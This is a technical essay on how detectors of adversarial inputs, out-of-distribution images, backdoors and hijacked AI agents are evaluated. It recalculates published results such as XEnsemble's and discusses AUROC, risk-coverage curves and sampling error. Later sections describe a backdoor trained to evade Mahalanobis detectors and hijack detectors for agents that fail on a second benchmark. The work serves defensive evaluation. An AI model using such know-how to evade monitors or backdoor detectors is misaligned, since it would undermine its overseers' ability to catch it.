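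XEnsemble does raise false alarms. Elsewhere in the paper, Wei and Liu report how it handles normal CIFAR-10 images, and the versions with cleaned copies flag between 1.7 and 5.6 percent of them. Putting these rates into Wei and Liu's own formula gives:

| Team | False-alarm rate | Miss rate, TinyImageNet | Listed error | Recalculated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
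| All five models | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Most diverse | 5.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Wei and Liu don't report the figures in the last column, which are calculated from their tables. The calculation assumes that the OOD results come from the versions with cleaned copies. This seems right because another table lists the same OOD figures next to those versions' scores on normal images. If the OOD results came from the model teams alone, the errors would be between 0.5 and 1.1 percent.

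With the recalculated errors, XEnsemble still beats Leave-out's 3.8 percent on TinyImageNet, but by a much smaller margin. Its most diverse team makes about three quarters as many mistakes as Leave-out, rather than the roughly one thirty-eighth that the listed errors suggest.

On LSUN, the recalculated errors are 2.5 percent for the random team, 1.3 percent for all five models and 3.0 percent for the most diverse team. Wei and Liu list 3.7 percent for Leave-out, but its detection rate of 99.6 percent implies an error of 2.7 percent at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. The most diverse team therefore does slightly worse than Leave-out.

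Leave-out's LSUN result is one of several questionable ones. Of the 24 detection errors listed for softmax, ODIN, Mahalanobis and Leave-out, 19 match their detection rates to within 0.1 points. The other five are too high by 1 to 11 points. For example, the 22.5 percent for softmax in the table above should be 11.5. These are probably copying mistakes, but each makes a competing method look worse.

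For CIFAR-100, the paper's tables give XEnsemble's detection rates but not its false-alarm rates, so we can only calculate how high its false-alarm rate could be before a competitor has a lower detection error. The best competitor on TinyImageNet is Mahalanobis, with an error of 7.8 percent. Detection error averages the miss and false-alarm rates, and XEnsemble's most diverse team misses almost nothing, so its error is lower if it flags less than about 15.6 percent of normal images. It may well do so, but the margin is too small to be sure. The team flags 17.5 percent of normal images on ImageNet and 5.6 percent on CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy of 76.65 percent lies between those of the classifiers for the other two datasets.

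### The AUROC of a single operating point

Software will calculate an AUROC for a system that only answers "flag" or "pass". Suppose it has false-alarm rate *F* and detection rate *D*. Straight lines join the point (*F*, *D*) to the bottom left and top right corners of the ROC plot, and the area under them is a triangle plus a trapezoid:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{F D}{2} + \frac{(1-F)(D+1)}{2} = \frac{D + (1-F)}{2}$$

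Balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of normal inputs that pass. It equals one minus the equal-weight detection error, so reporting both adds no information beyond reporting one.

Counting pairs of one deceptive and one normal input gives the same formula. The deceptive input scores higher when the system flags it and passes the normal one, which happens with probability *D*(1 − *F*). If the system flags both or passes both, they tie, and the pair counts as half.

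Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, shows that the treatment of ties strongly affects the AUROC. If ties get no credit, the area is *D*(1 − *F*) instead. In Muschelli's example, a test detects 50 of 85 positive cases and clears 52 of 84 negative ones. Its AUROC is 0.604 with half credit for ties and 0.364 with none. Most software gives the first value, but in the statistics program Stata, one command gave 0.604 and another gave 0.364.

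Muschelli also objects that the straight lines suggest operating points the test can't reach. A system could technically reach them by randomly ignoring some of its alarms or randomly flagging extra inputs, but hardly anyone would want to run it that way.

Reducing a score to one decision usually lowers AUROC because it discards most of the ranking of the inputs. The bell-curve detector from the earlier examples has an AUROC of 0.91, but if we keep only its decisions at a threshold of 1.645, the formula gives (0.751 + 0.95)/2, or 0.85. At a threshold of 3, it gives 0.75, although the underlying ranking is the same.

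For XEnsemble on TinyImageNet, the formula gives 0.980 for the random team, 0.990 for all five models and 0.971 for the most diverse team. All three are below Leave-out's listed AUROC of 0.993, but the comparison is unfair to XEnsemble because that AUROC covers Leave-out's whole curve. At its 5 percent point alone, Leave-out would get 0.962.

Wei and Liu's listed AUROCs are too high to come from single points. On LSUN, the random team has a detection rate of 98.6 percent, so even with no false alarms its single-point AUROC would be 0.993, but they list 0.999. A full curve through the same point could have that area, which suggests that they ranked the images by a graded score. If so, an FPR95 could be computed for XEnsemble.

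### Is the vote a threshold?

XEnsemble's agreement level of 0.5 is a cut-off, even though Wei and Liu didn't tune it on OOD data. A stricter level would flag more inputs, both in-distribution and OOD, just as a lower threshold on a detection score would.

A detector that doesn't need tuning on OOD data has an advantage over ODIN, whose results can depend heavily on its settings. In Wei and Liu's comparison, with the temperature at 1,000, raising the perturbation size from 0.0014 to 0.01 lowers ODIN's detection rate on TinyImageNet from 93.8 to 54.2 percent.

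XEnsemble's agreement level determines how many normal inputs it flags, even if the level isn't tuned. A hospital that could review only 1 percent of its images would have to change the level, the team of models or the number of cleaned copies.

To see what varying the level does, consider an invented ensemble of five models. For each input, count how many models support the most popular label:

| Votes for the top label | Normal inputs per 1,000 | Deceptive inputs per 1,000 |
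|---|---|---|
| 5 | 880 | 40 |
| 4 | 70 | 110 |
| 3 | 30 | 250 |
| 2 | 15 | 400 |
| 1 | 5 | 200 |

If the ensemble requires a majority, it flags every input with one or two votes for the top label. Other rules give other operating points:

| Votes required to pass | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC from this point alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2% | 60% | 0.79 |
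| 4 | 5% | 85% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 12% | 96% | 0.92 |

Joining all four points gives an AUROC of 0.95. Every row uses the same models, so reporting only the majority vote would make this ensemble look much worse at ranking inputs than it is.

Here one of the rules happens to flag exactly 5 percent of normal inputs, so its miss rate of 15 percent can be compared with another detector's FPR95. An ensemble with only a few models may have no rule that flags exactly 5 percent. XEnsemble can vary its cut-off more finely because it also measures the L1 distance between predictions, which can take any value from 0 to 2.

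Coarse scores can lower an ordinary classifier's AUROC too. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) stored a CIFAR-10 classifier's logits as 16-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones. Many softmax confidences then rounded to exactly 1, producing ties. The AUROC for telling the classifier's correct answers from its mistakes fell from 94.9 to 69.3 percent, although the classifier was unchanged.

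### Matching the false-alarm rates

When an ensemble has only one operating point, the simplest fair comparison is to set the threshold detector to the same false-alarm rate. If the ensemble flags 3.6 percent of normal inputs, the detector's threshold is set so that it also flags 3.6 percent, and the method with fewer misses is better at that rate. This comparison doesn't require AUROC or a choice of how to weight misses against false alarms.

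The published numbers are sometimes enough to compare an ensemble defense with a threshold detector. XEnsemble's random team detects 99.6 percent of TinyImageNet images at a 3.6 percent false alarm rate, and Leave-out detects 97.4 percent at 5 percent. A stricter threshold would lower Leave-out's false alarms but can't raise its detection rate, so the random team detects at least 2.2 points more at a 3.6 percent false alarm rate. By the same reasoning, the team of all five models also outperforms Leave-out.

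LSUN is less clear:

| Method | False-alarm rate | Detection rate, LSUN |
|---|---|---|
| XEnsemble, all five models | 1.7% | 99.2% |
| XEnsemble, random team | 3.6% | 98.6% |
| Leave-out | 5.0% | 99.6% |
| XEnsemble, most diverse team | 5.6% | 99.6% |

Leave-out beats the most diverse team because it catches the same share of OOD images with fewer false alarms. We can't rank leave-out against the other two teams without knowing its detection rate at their false-alarm rates. The random team is worse than the team of all five models, which has fewer false alarms and fewer misses.

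### How other ensemble papers report their results

In *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017) set an explicit threshold on how much an ensemble disagrees. They train five models to agree on normal images and disagree on images with random noise. Each model ranks the labels, giving 0 to its first choice, 1 to its second and so on. The ensemble adds up the ranks for each label, and the smallest total is the disagreement score. If all five models put "horse" first, the score is 0. The ensemble flags an image if its score is above 5.

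Bagnall and colleagues chose their ensemble's threshold to keep false alarms low on normal validation images. So an ensemble's threshold can be tuned without OOD data or adversarial examples.

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble flags 4.6 percent of normal images. Its accuracy is 81.6 percent on all normal images and 83.9 percent on those it accepts. It flags 39.2 percent of images with harmless random noise added, and this false-alarm rate also matters to anyone who expects noisy cameras.

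Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, report both rates too. One of their defenses pairs a classifier with a second model that learned from images cut into blocks and shuffled. For the FGSM attack, the results with four and nine blocks were as follows (MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits):

| Dataset | Blocks | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC from this point (calculated) |
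|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 74% | 8% | 0.830 |
| MNIST | 9 | 87% | 19% | 0.840 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 72% | 24% | 0.740 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 75% | 26% | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 84% | 34% | 0.750 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 88% | 37% | 0.755 |

Alam and colleagues describe the nine-block version as more robust but more prone to false alarms. The last column suggests that the two versions separate normal from altered images about equally well. Using more blocks mostly has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

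The paper compares its defenses with three others using only the attack success rate, which favors whichever system flags more inputs. It also states that the method doesn't compromise accuracy, because the original classifier still provides the labels. But on CIFAR-10 the nine-block version flags at least a quarter of normal images, and those images get no label unless somebody reviews them.

For the nine-block version on CIFAR-10, the reported false-alarm rate is 26 percent for FGSM and 31 percent for BIM. This difference is odd because false alarms concern only normal images, so the attack shouldn't matter. Perhaps each attack was tested with a different sample of normal images.

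Another way to combine models is to average their weights. *Average of Pruning* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) does this with one network at many stages of training, which approximates an ensemble without running several models. The result is a single classifier with a continuous score, so the paper can report its AUROC, FPR95 and accuracy in the same table as other detectors. The accuracy column is useful because some methods change the classifier. On CIFAR-100, the training method VOS has nearly the same AUROC as ODIN (81.1 against 81.0 percent), but its classifier is 1.2 points less accurate.

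### Accuracy on the inputs a system accepts

Unlike a threshold detector, XEnsemble changes the classifier's labels as well as flagging inputs, so detection metrics cover only part of its effect. An ensemble can replace a correct label with a wrong one without flagging the input, and neither its false-alarm rate nor its miss rate includes this error.

Bagnall and colleagues' pair of numbers, the share accepted and the accuracy on accepted inputs, makes it visible. The same calculation for XEnsemble on normal CIFAR-10 images gives:

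| System | Share accepted | Accuracy on accepted images | Wrong labels per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected classifier | 100% | 94.8% | 52 |
| Most diverse team, models only | 98.1% | 96.0% | 40 |
| Random team with cleaned copies | 96.4% | 91.6% | 81 |
| All five models with cleaned copies | 98.3% | 92.4% | 75 |
| Most diverse team with cleaned copies | 94.4% | 94.1% | 55 |

The three versions with cleaned copies are less accurate on the images they accept than the unprotected classifier is on all images. Flagging images at random would have left the classifier's accuracy on the accepted images unchanged. The team of all five models has the lowest recalculated detection error but gives more wrong labels than the most diverse team.

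These mistakes matter most when deceptive inputs are rare. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD images like those in TinyImageNet. If ODIN runs on the same classifier as XEnsemble, the totals are:

| System | Flagged | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0 | 611 |
| ODIN | 589 | at most 517 |
| XEnsemble, all five models | 272 | 740 |
| XEnsemble, most diverse team | 656 | 549 |

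Every accepted OOD image counts as a wrong label here. ODIN's total is an upper limit, because some of the 495 normal images it flags would have been mislabeled anyway. It flags fewer images than the most diverse team and produces fewer wrong labels, even though it misses 6 OOD images and the team misses almost none. The team of all five models produces more wrong labels than using no defense, and would until about 2.3 percent of the images were OOD.

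The example leaves out adversarial inputs, which are XEnsemble's main target. A system under frequent attack could easily gain more from the errors XEnsemble repairs or flags than it loses on normal images.

### Risk-coverage curves

Each row of the last two tables describes one setting. A risk-coverage curve shows the same trade-off at every setting. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk as the average loss on those inputs. If every wrong label counts as a loss of 1,

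$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{accepted inputs with a wrong label}}{\text{accepted inputs}}$$

In the example with 100 OOD images, the most diverse team has a coverage of 93.4 percent and a selective risk of 5.9 percent. ODIN is better on both metrics at these settings, with a coverage of 94.1 percent and a selective risk of at most 5.5 percent. Varying XEnsemble's agreement level and ODIN's threshold would show whether ODIN is also better at other settings.

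Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under this curve, AURC, as the main metric for systems meant to prevent a classifier's unnoticed mistakes. AURC is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. They object to judging a confidence score separately from its classifier, because a method can raise its AUROC by damaging the classifier so that it makes mistakes that are easy to detect.

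ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate how confident the classifier should be. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. ConfidNet is better at telling correct answers from mistakes, but dropout makes the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the average selective risk (AURC) is 7.3 percent for ConfidNet and 6.7 percent for dropout, so dropout is the better choice by this metric.

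AURC has a weakness of its own. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes the excessive effect of mistakes made with high confidence. Suppose a classifier gets one of ten images wrong. We can calculate the average risk over the ten possible coverages, depending on where the mistake falls in the confidence ranking:

| Rank of the mistake | Average selective risk | Average share of all images accepted with a wrong label |
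|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.065 | 0.05 |

Moving the mistake from first to second place improves the average selective risk by 0.10, while moving it from fifth to sixth improves it by only 0.02. At the lowest coverage the system accepts a single image, so one mistake there means a risk of 100 percent. The last column always divides by all ten images, so each step down the ranking improves it by 0.01.

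The paper recommends this second kind of average, called AUGRC, and shows that it depends only on the classifier's accuracy *a* and on *R*, the AUROC for telling correct answers from mistakes:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-R)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

A classifier with 95 percent accuracy and *R* = 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.0060. One with 92 percent accuracy and *R* = 0.93 has an AUGRC of 0.0084, which is worse despite the better ranking.

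For tests with unfamiliar classes, Jaeger and colleagues count every accepted OOD image as a mistake but exclude the normal images that the classifier gets wrong, to keep the focus on OOD detection. This works well for comparing scores on one fixed classifier, but for XEnsemble it would hide most of the downside of relabeling. In the example above, the most diverse team's 549 wrong labels would fall to fewer than one.

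## How far do the scores carry over to other data and other attacks?

A detector's published score comes from one sample of normal inputs and one of deceptive inputs. The score can change with another sample, another source of images or a better-informed attacker. The change can be small, but XEnsemble's average defense success rate (DSR) fell from 96 percent to 0 when the attacker knew all of its models.

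### Sampling error

Wei and Liu measured each DSR on 100 altered images. XEnsemble's most diverse team succeeded on 97 images from one version of the JSMA attack and on 95 from the other. For a measured rate *p* on *n* images, the Wilson formula gives a 95 percent interval for the true rate:

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

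For 95 successes the interval runs from 88.8 to 97.8 percent, and for 97 it runs from 91.5 to 99.0 percent. The two intervals overlap for most of their length, so the test can't show that XEnsemble handles one version better than the other.

Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap. When two defenses face the same images, a sharper test counts only the images on which exactly one of them succeeds. If the defenses are equally good, each such image is a coin toss, so the same defense would succeed on all of five such images one time in 16, and on all of six one time in 32. A gap must therefore be at least six images in 100 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Only two of XEnsemble's eleven comparisons with NIC show a gap that large. NIC leads by seven images on FGSM, and XEnsemble leads by seven on one version of JSMA.

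The average over the eleven attacks is less precise than an average over 1,100 separate photographs would be. All eleven attacks started from the same 100 photographs, and a photograph that is hard to defend against one attack is probably hard to defend against others.

AUROC and FPR95 aren't simple success rates, so the usual way to get an interval is the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new sample of normal scores from the measured ones, with replacement, and do the same for the deceptive scores.
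2. Recalculate the metric, including any threshold it uses.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results.

Abbasi and colleagues use 2,000 repetitions for their detectors of hijacked agents. For the bell-curve detector from the earlier examples, we can calculate the approximate margins directly:

| Test inputs of each kind | AUROC | FPR95 as a miss rate | FPR95 as a false-alarm rate |
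|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 25% ± 11 points | 61% ± 33 points |
| 10,000 | 0.910 ± 0.004 | 24.9% ± 1.1 points | 61.4% ± 3.3 points |

FPR95 is less certain because only a few inputs determine its threshold. With 100 inputs of each kind, the margin for the miss rate is 11 points, but an interval that treated the threshold as exact would give only 8.5. FPR95 is even less certain when it measures false alarms, because this detector's lowest scores for deceptive inputs are widely scattered.

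Adding more normal inputs, which are usually easy to collect, doesn't always help much. With 100 deceptive inputs and 10,000 normal ones, the margin for AUROC shrinks only from 0.043 to 0.040.

### Near and far test sets

An interval of this kind covers only new samples from the same sources. The OpenOOD benchmark shows how a detector does on different sources by dividing its out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets into near and far sets, by how much they resemble the normal data. When CIFAR-10 is the normal data, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which also consist of small photographs of objects. The far sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, scenes and textures.

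*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* lists recent AUROCs, in percent:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| Softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Energy (combines all logits) | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 79.9 | 79.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 |
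| Functional attribution, one input at a time | 86.5 | 90.4 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| Functional attribution, all inputs together | 85.2 | 93.9 | 76.9 | 86.2 |

Functional attribution, the paper's own method, slightly varies the network's weights and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs. The version in the last row has the best far scores, but it compares the test inputs with one another, so it can't score any input until it has all of them.

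Every detector does better on the far sets than on the near sets when CIFAR-10 is the normal data. With CIFAR-100, softmax, energy and ODIN do slightly worse on the far sets, so far sets are not always easier to detect. ODIN also trails plain softmax in three of the four columns, although it beat softmax by a wide margin in its original paper. The networks, the OOD images and the tuning all differ between the two tests, and any of them could be the reason.

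A detector's average score over near and far OOD sets can be a poor guide to its score on either kind. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that run on vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the labels. One of these detectors, MCM, is a version of the softmax score. With ImageNet as the normal data and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, MCM missed 60.7 percent of OOD images on average, but 84.3 percent on the two near sets and 45.0 percent on the three far ones. Its miss rate on individual sets ranged from 31.9 percent on iNaturalist (plants and animals) to 88.7 percent on SSB-hard, a near set.

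### When the best detector changes

A detector could score lower on new data and still be the best one available. De la Jara and colleagues tested whether that holds by running seven detectors on 17 normal datasets with the same vision-language model, CLIP. These are some of the miss rates at 5 percent false alarms:

| Normal data | MaxLogit | Energy | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
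| ImageNet | 75% | 97% | 61% | 96% | 47% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 2% | 21% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61% | 22% | 98% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 78% | 83% | 39% | 89% |
| MNIST (digits) | 24% | 33% | 32% | 0% | 70% |
| Mean of 16 datasets | 51% | 68% | 56% | 35% | 37% |
| Worst of 16 datasets | 100% | 100% | 98% | 96% | 89% |

Each of the seven detectors misses more than 80 percent of the images it should flag on at least one dataset, while flagging images at random would miss 95 percent. Mahalanobis has the best mean but is useless on ImageNet, the dataset most research of this kind uses to compare detectors.

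MaxLogit measures how well the picture matches its best label, while MCM measures how far that label stands out from the others. The satellite images in EuroSAT match none of their labels distinctly, so MCM provides almost no useful signal there. NegLabel also compares the picture with unrelated words from WordNet, a lexical database. It selects nearly the same words for CIFAR-100 and MNIST as for ImageNet, but they help only on ImageNet.

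Part of the pattern may come from the tests. For most of the 17 datasets, the OOD images come from one shared pool, and De la Jara and colleagues didn't remove pictures that show subjects from the normal classes, which is why they call these stress tests. The ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and MNIST results use OpenOOD's own pairings, which don't have this problem, and the best detector still differs among them.

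The best detector can also depend on the vision-language model. De la Jara and colleagues compared five detectors in 13 settings (12 datasets and one group of six picture styles) on CLIP and two other models. The best detector changed with the model in 7 of the 13 settings. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the plain softmax score beats MaxLogit with CLIP, missing 32.6 percent while MaxLogit misses 45.5 percent. With SigLIP2, MaxLogit does better, missing 10.9 percent while the softmax score misses 19.4 percent. Few of these changes come from near-ties. When the researchers resampled the images, the same detector came first more than 95 percent of the time in 33 of the 39 combinations of setting and model.

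### OOD images that are not OOD

Different datasets can contain the same pictures. De la Jara and colleagues found the same photograph of an igloo in both ImageNet and Places, a collection of scenes that researchers have long used as OOD data for ImageNet. A detector that accepts the copy from Places is counted as missing an OOD input, although the picture is in-distribution.

To see how close the datasets are more generally, the researchers compared each picture with 25,000 ImageNet images and recorded its similarity to the closest one. They set a threshold that 95 percent of other ImageNet images pass. Between 93.7 and 99.3 percent of the pictures from four traditional OOD sets also passed, so a detector based on this similarity would do no better than chance. The traditional "far" sets therefore aren't visually far from ImageNet. This doesn't mean that most of the pictures are duplicates,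 and the researchers say that the test can't estimate how many are.

Mislabeled images put a ceiling on every detector's score. If a share *q* of the "OOD" images is really normal, even a perfect detector can't separate that share from the normal data, so

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1-\frac{q}{2}, \qquad \text{miss rate at 5\% false alarms} \ge 0.95\,q$$

With *q* at 10 percent, no detector could get an AUROC above 0.95 or miss fewer than 9.5 percent unless it used some other difference between the datasets, such as image compression.

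### Tuning on the test outliers

Many detectors have settings to choose, and choosing them on the OOD images in the test inflates the score in two ways. The first is that the setting with the best score may have been partly lucky. Suppose ten settings all have a true miss rate of 25 percent, and a researcher tries each on a separate sample of 100 OOD images. On average, the lowest of the ten measured miss rates will be about 18 percent. If all ten runs use the same images, the effect is smaller but doesn't disappear. Measuring the chosen setting on fresh images removes this bias.

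A detector's settings may suit only the source of the images used to tune them, and testing on fresh images from that source doesn't solve this problem. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) examines a Mahalanobis detector that adds up scores from several layers of the network, using tuned weights. The best weights depended heavily on the OOD set used for tuning. They favored the early layers for one medical dataset, the middle layers for another and the late layers for ImageNet. Even the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet led to different weights. Krumpl and colleagues have a stake in this result because they propose a detector that needs no such tuning, but they accept that tuning can help someone who has representative OOD examples.

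A method can depend on the tests used to develop it even if no OOD images are used to fit it. CEG, a method from De la Jara and colleagues, adds two checks to an existing detector and flags an image if it is unusual by any of the three. They developed it with CLIP on reduced versions of five OpenOOD tests. With CLIP, adding CEG to MCM lowered the miss rate on all five full tests. When they applied it to two other models without changing its settings, the average still improved for both, but the miss rate rose in five of the ten combinations of test and model. The results on these two models are probably a better guide than the CLIP results to how often CEG would raise the miss rate on a new model.

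### One average, many attacks

The choice of attacks affects a score as much as the choice of images. Wei and Liu's CIFAR-10 results give the following DSRs over eleven attacks:

| Defense | Average (calculated) | Lowest | Attack with the lowest DSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 62.6% | 4.1% | JSMA |
| LID | 70.8% | 52% | BIM |
| MagNet | 94.0% | 75% | Carlini-Wagner |
| NIC | 98.0% | 90% | JSMA |
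| XEnsemble, most diverse team | 97.1% | 93% | FGSM |

Feature squeezing has a DSR of 100 percent on three of the attacks, which makes it easy to miss that it fails almost completely on one version of JSMA. An attacker who can choose the method would use that version, so the lowest DSR is a better measure of security than the average. The average is more useful when attackers can't tell which method works best.

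The average also depends on how the researchers count attacks. Six of the eleven are versions of Carlini-Wagner, and feature squeezing does well on those. If the five attack families had equal weight, its average would fall from 62.6 to 47.7 percent.

Wei and Liu's published averages also include two OOD datasets. XEnsemble leads NIC in these averages, by 97.5 to 97.0 percent, but trails it when the OOD datasets are excluded.

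Newer detectors also vary by attack. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tests mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has trained a model to respond to. Its rating for detectors is close to one minus the best-threshold detection error, so 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. STRIP, which checks how a model's predictions vary when the input is disturbed, averages 0.78 on seven CIFAR-10 backdoors, but it gets 0.975 on TrojanNN and 0.500 on WaNet, which warps the picture slightly. One version of functional attribution varies less, from 0.913 to 0.994, but its detection error is still about 9 percent on the hardest backdoors and less than 1 percent on the easiest.

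### Attackers who know the defense

Besides attackers who knew only the protected classifier, Wei and Liu tested better-informed ones, using six versions of Carlini-Wagner against a team of models without the cleaned copies of the image:

| What the attacker knew | How the defense chose its team | Average DSR |
|---|---|---|
| The protected classifier only | – | 96% |
| The classifier and two of the five other models | at random for each image | 84% |
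| The classifier and two of the five other models | the same team every time | 61% |
| All the models | either way | 0% |

Choosing the team at random helps against an attacker with partial knowledge, but not against one who knows every model. Wei and Liu expect that the cleaned copies, a larger pool of models and more randomness would make such attacks harder. They didn't test this, so the 93 percent and similar figures for the full system apply only to attackers who don't know it exists.

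The relevant figure, 0 or 96 percent, depends on how well the owner can keep the models secret. XEnsemble's CIFAR-10 models came from a public software library, which makes them harder to keep secret.

Few evaluations test a detector against attackers who adapt to it. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven studies of agent detectors and found only one that did.

Even when a study includes an attack designed to evade detection, the scores depend on which detector the attacker was trying to evade. The functional attribution paper includes a language model with a backdoor trained to hide from Mahalanobis detectors. A Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.943 on an ordinary backdoor and 0.660 on the hidden one, while functional attribution had 1.000 on both. But nobody had trained the backdoor to evade functional attribution, so the 1.000 doesn't show how well it would detect a backdoor that was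 trained to evade it.

### Certified detection

A certified detection rate doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. A detector is certified for a budget *ε* if it flags every altered input that lies within distance *ε* of the original and changes the classifier's label. The certificate therefore covers all attacks within the budget, including new ones, while an ordinary detection rate covers only the attacks tested.

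Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, derive such a guarantee from the classifier's margin *q*, the gap between its highest output and the next highest. Suppose that moving the input by a distance *d* can never move the outputs by more than *L* × *d*. If an altered input *x′* within the budget has a different label than the original *x*, then

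$$q(x') \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon - q(x)$$

The attack has to reduce the original margin to zero before it can create a margin for the wrong label, and the budget limits the total change. The detector doesn't know the original input *x*, but the margin *q(x)* can't be negative, so flagging every input with a margin of at most √2*Lε* catches every successful attack within the budget. With *L* = 1 and *ε* = 0.5, for example, the cut-off is 0.71.

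False alarms are normal inputs whose margins also fall below the cut-off. For ordinary networks, the provable values of *L* are so large that the detector would flag nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a local value for each input, which makes the guarantee partial. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors flagged all the attacks they tried within the budget, and the certificate covered 62 to 82 percent of those attacks.

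Checking whether the certificate covers an attack requires the original image, which researchers have in a test but a deployed system doesn't. The 62 to 82 percent was thus measured on particular attacks and could be lower for others. Only a proven value of *L* for the whole network gives a guarantee for every attack within the budget.

Even the partial guarantee can come with a high false-alarm rate. At a budget of 0.5, one of the detectors flagged 93.6 percent of normal CIFAR-10 images, so a system that rejected flagged inputs would answer only about 64 of every 1,000 normal ones. When the classifier was adversarially trained, the false-alarm rate fell to 32.2 percent, and the detector still flagged at least 99 percent of attacks. On another network, with a budget of only 0.1, the method caught every attack in the test at a false-alarm rate of 3.6 percent.

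Zhang and colleagues therefore report the false-alarm rate next to the certified share. A report should also state the budget, because the certificate doesn't cover changes larger than the budget. It also doesn't cover OOD inputs, because they aren't altered versions of a normal input.

### Trained detectors on a second benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift's synthetic sessions and tested them on AgentDojo, which has recordings of real models using tools, so both the normal data and the attacks changed. None of the trained detectors did better than chance at ranking hijacked sessions above normal ones, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52.

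One of these detectors reached 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained and tested it on different parts of AgentDojo, so the benchmark isn't hard in itself. But the detector may have learned to recognize the benchmark's fixed attack phrases, which set the hijacked sessions apart, rather than hijacking itself. GPT-4o also produced 81.3 percent of the hijacked sessions, so traces of its style could help a detector identify them.

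Another obstacle is that only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and about 70 percent of the AgentDojo sessions contain none of those 7. A detector that relies on tool names therefore gets little usable information from AgentDojo. In a separate test on AgentDrift alone, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names. When the detectors recognized less than about half of the tool calls, their ranking reversed. Training with some tool names randomly hidden largely prevented the reversal.

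The two benchmarks also use different methods to build attacks and different definitions of a hijack, so the experiment can't show which difference hurt performance most.

AlignmentCheck, the prompt that has a language model judge each action, did carry over. It wasn't trained on either benchmark, and its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 as the judge. But if 2 percent of sessions were hijacked, only 9.6 percent of the alerts from its own rule would be correct.
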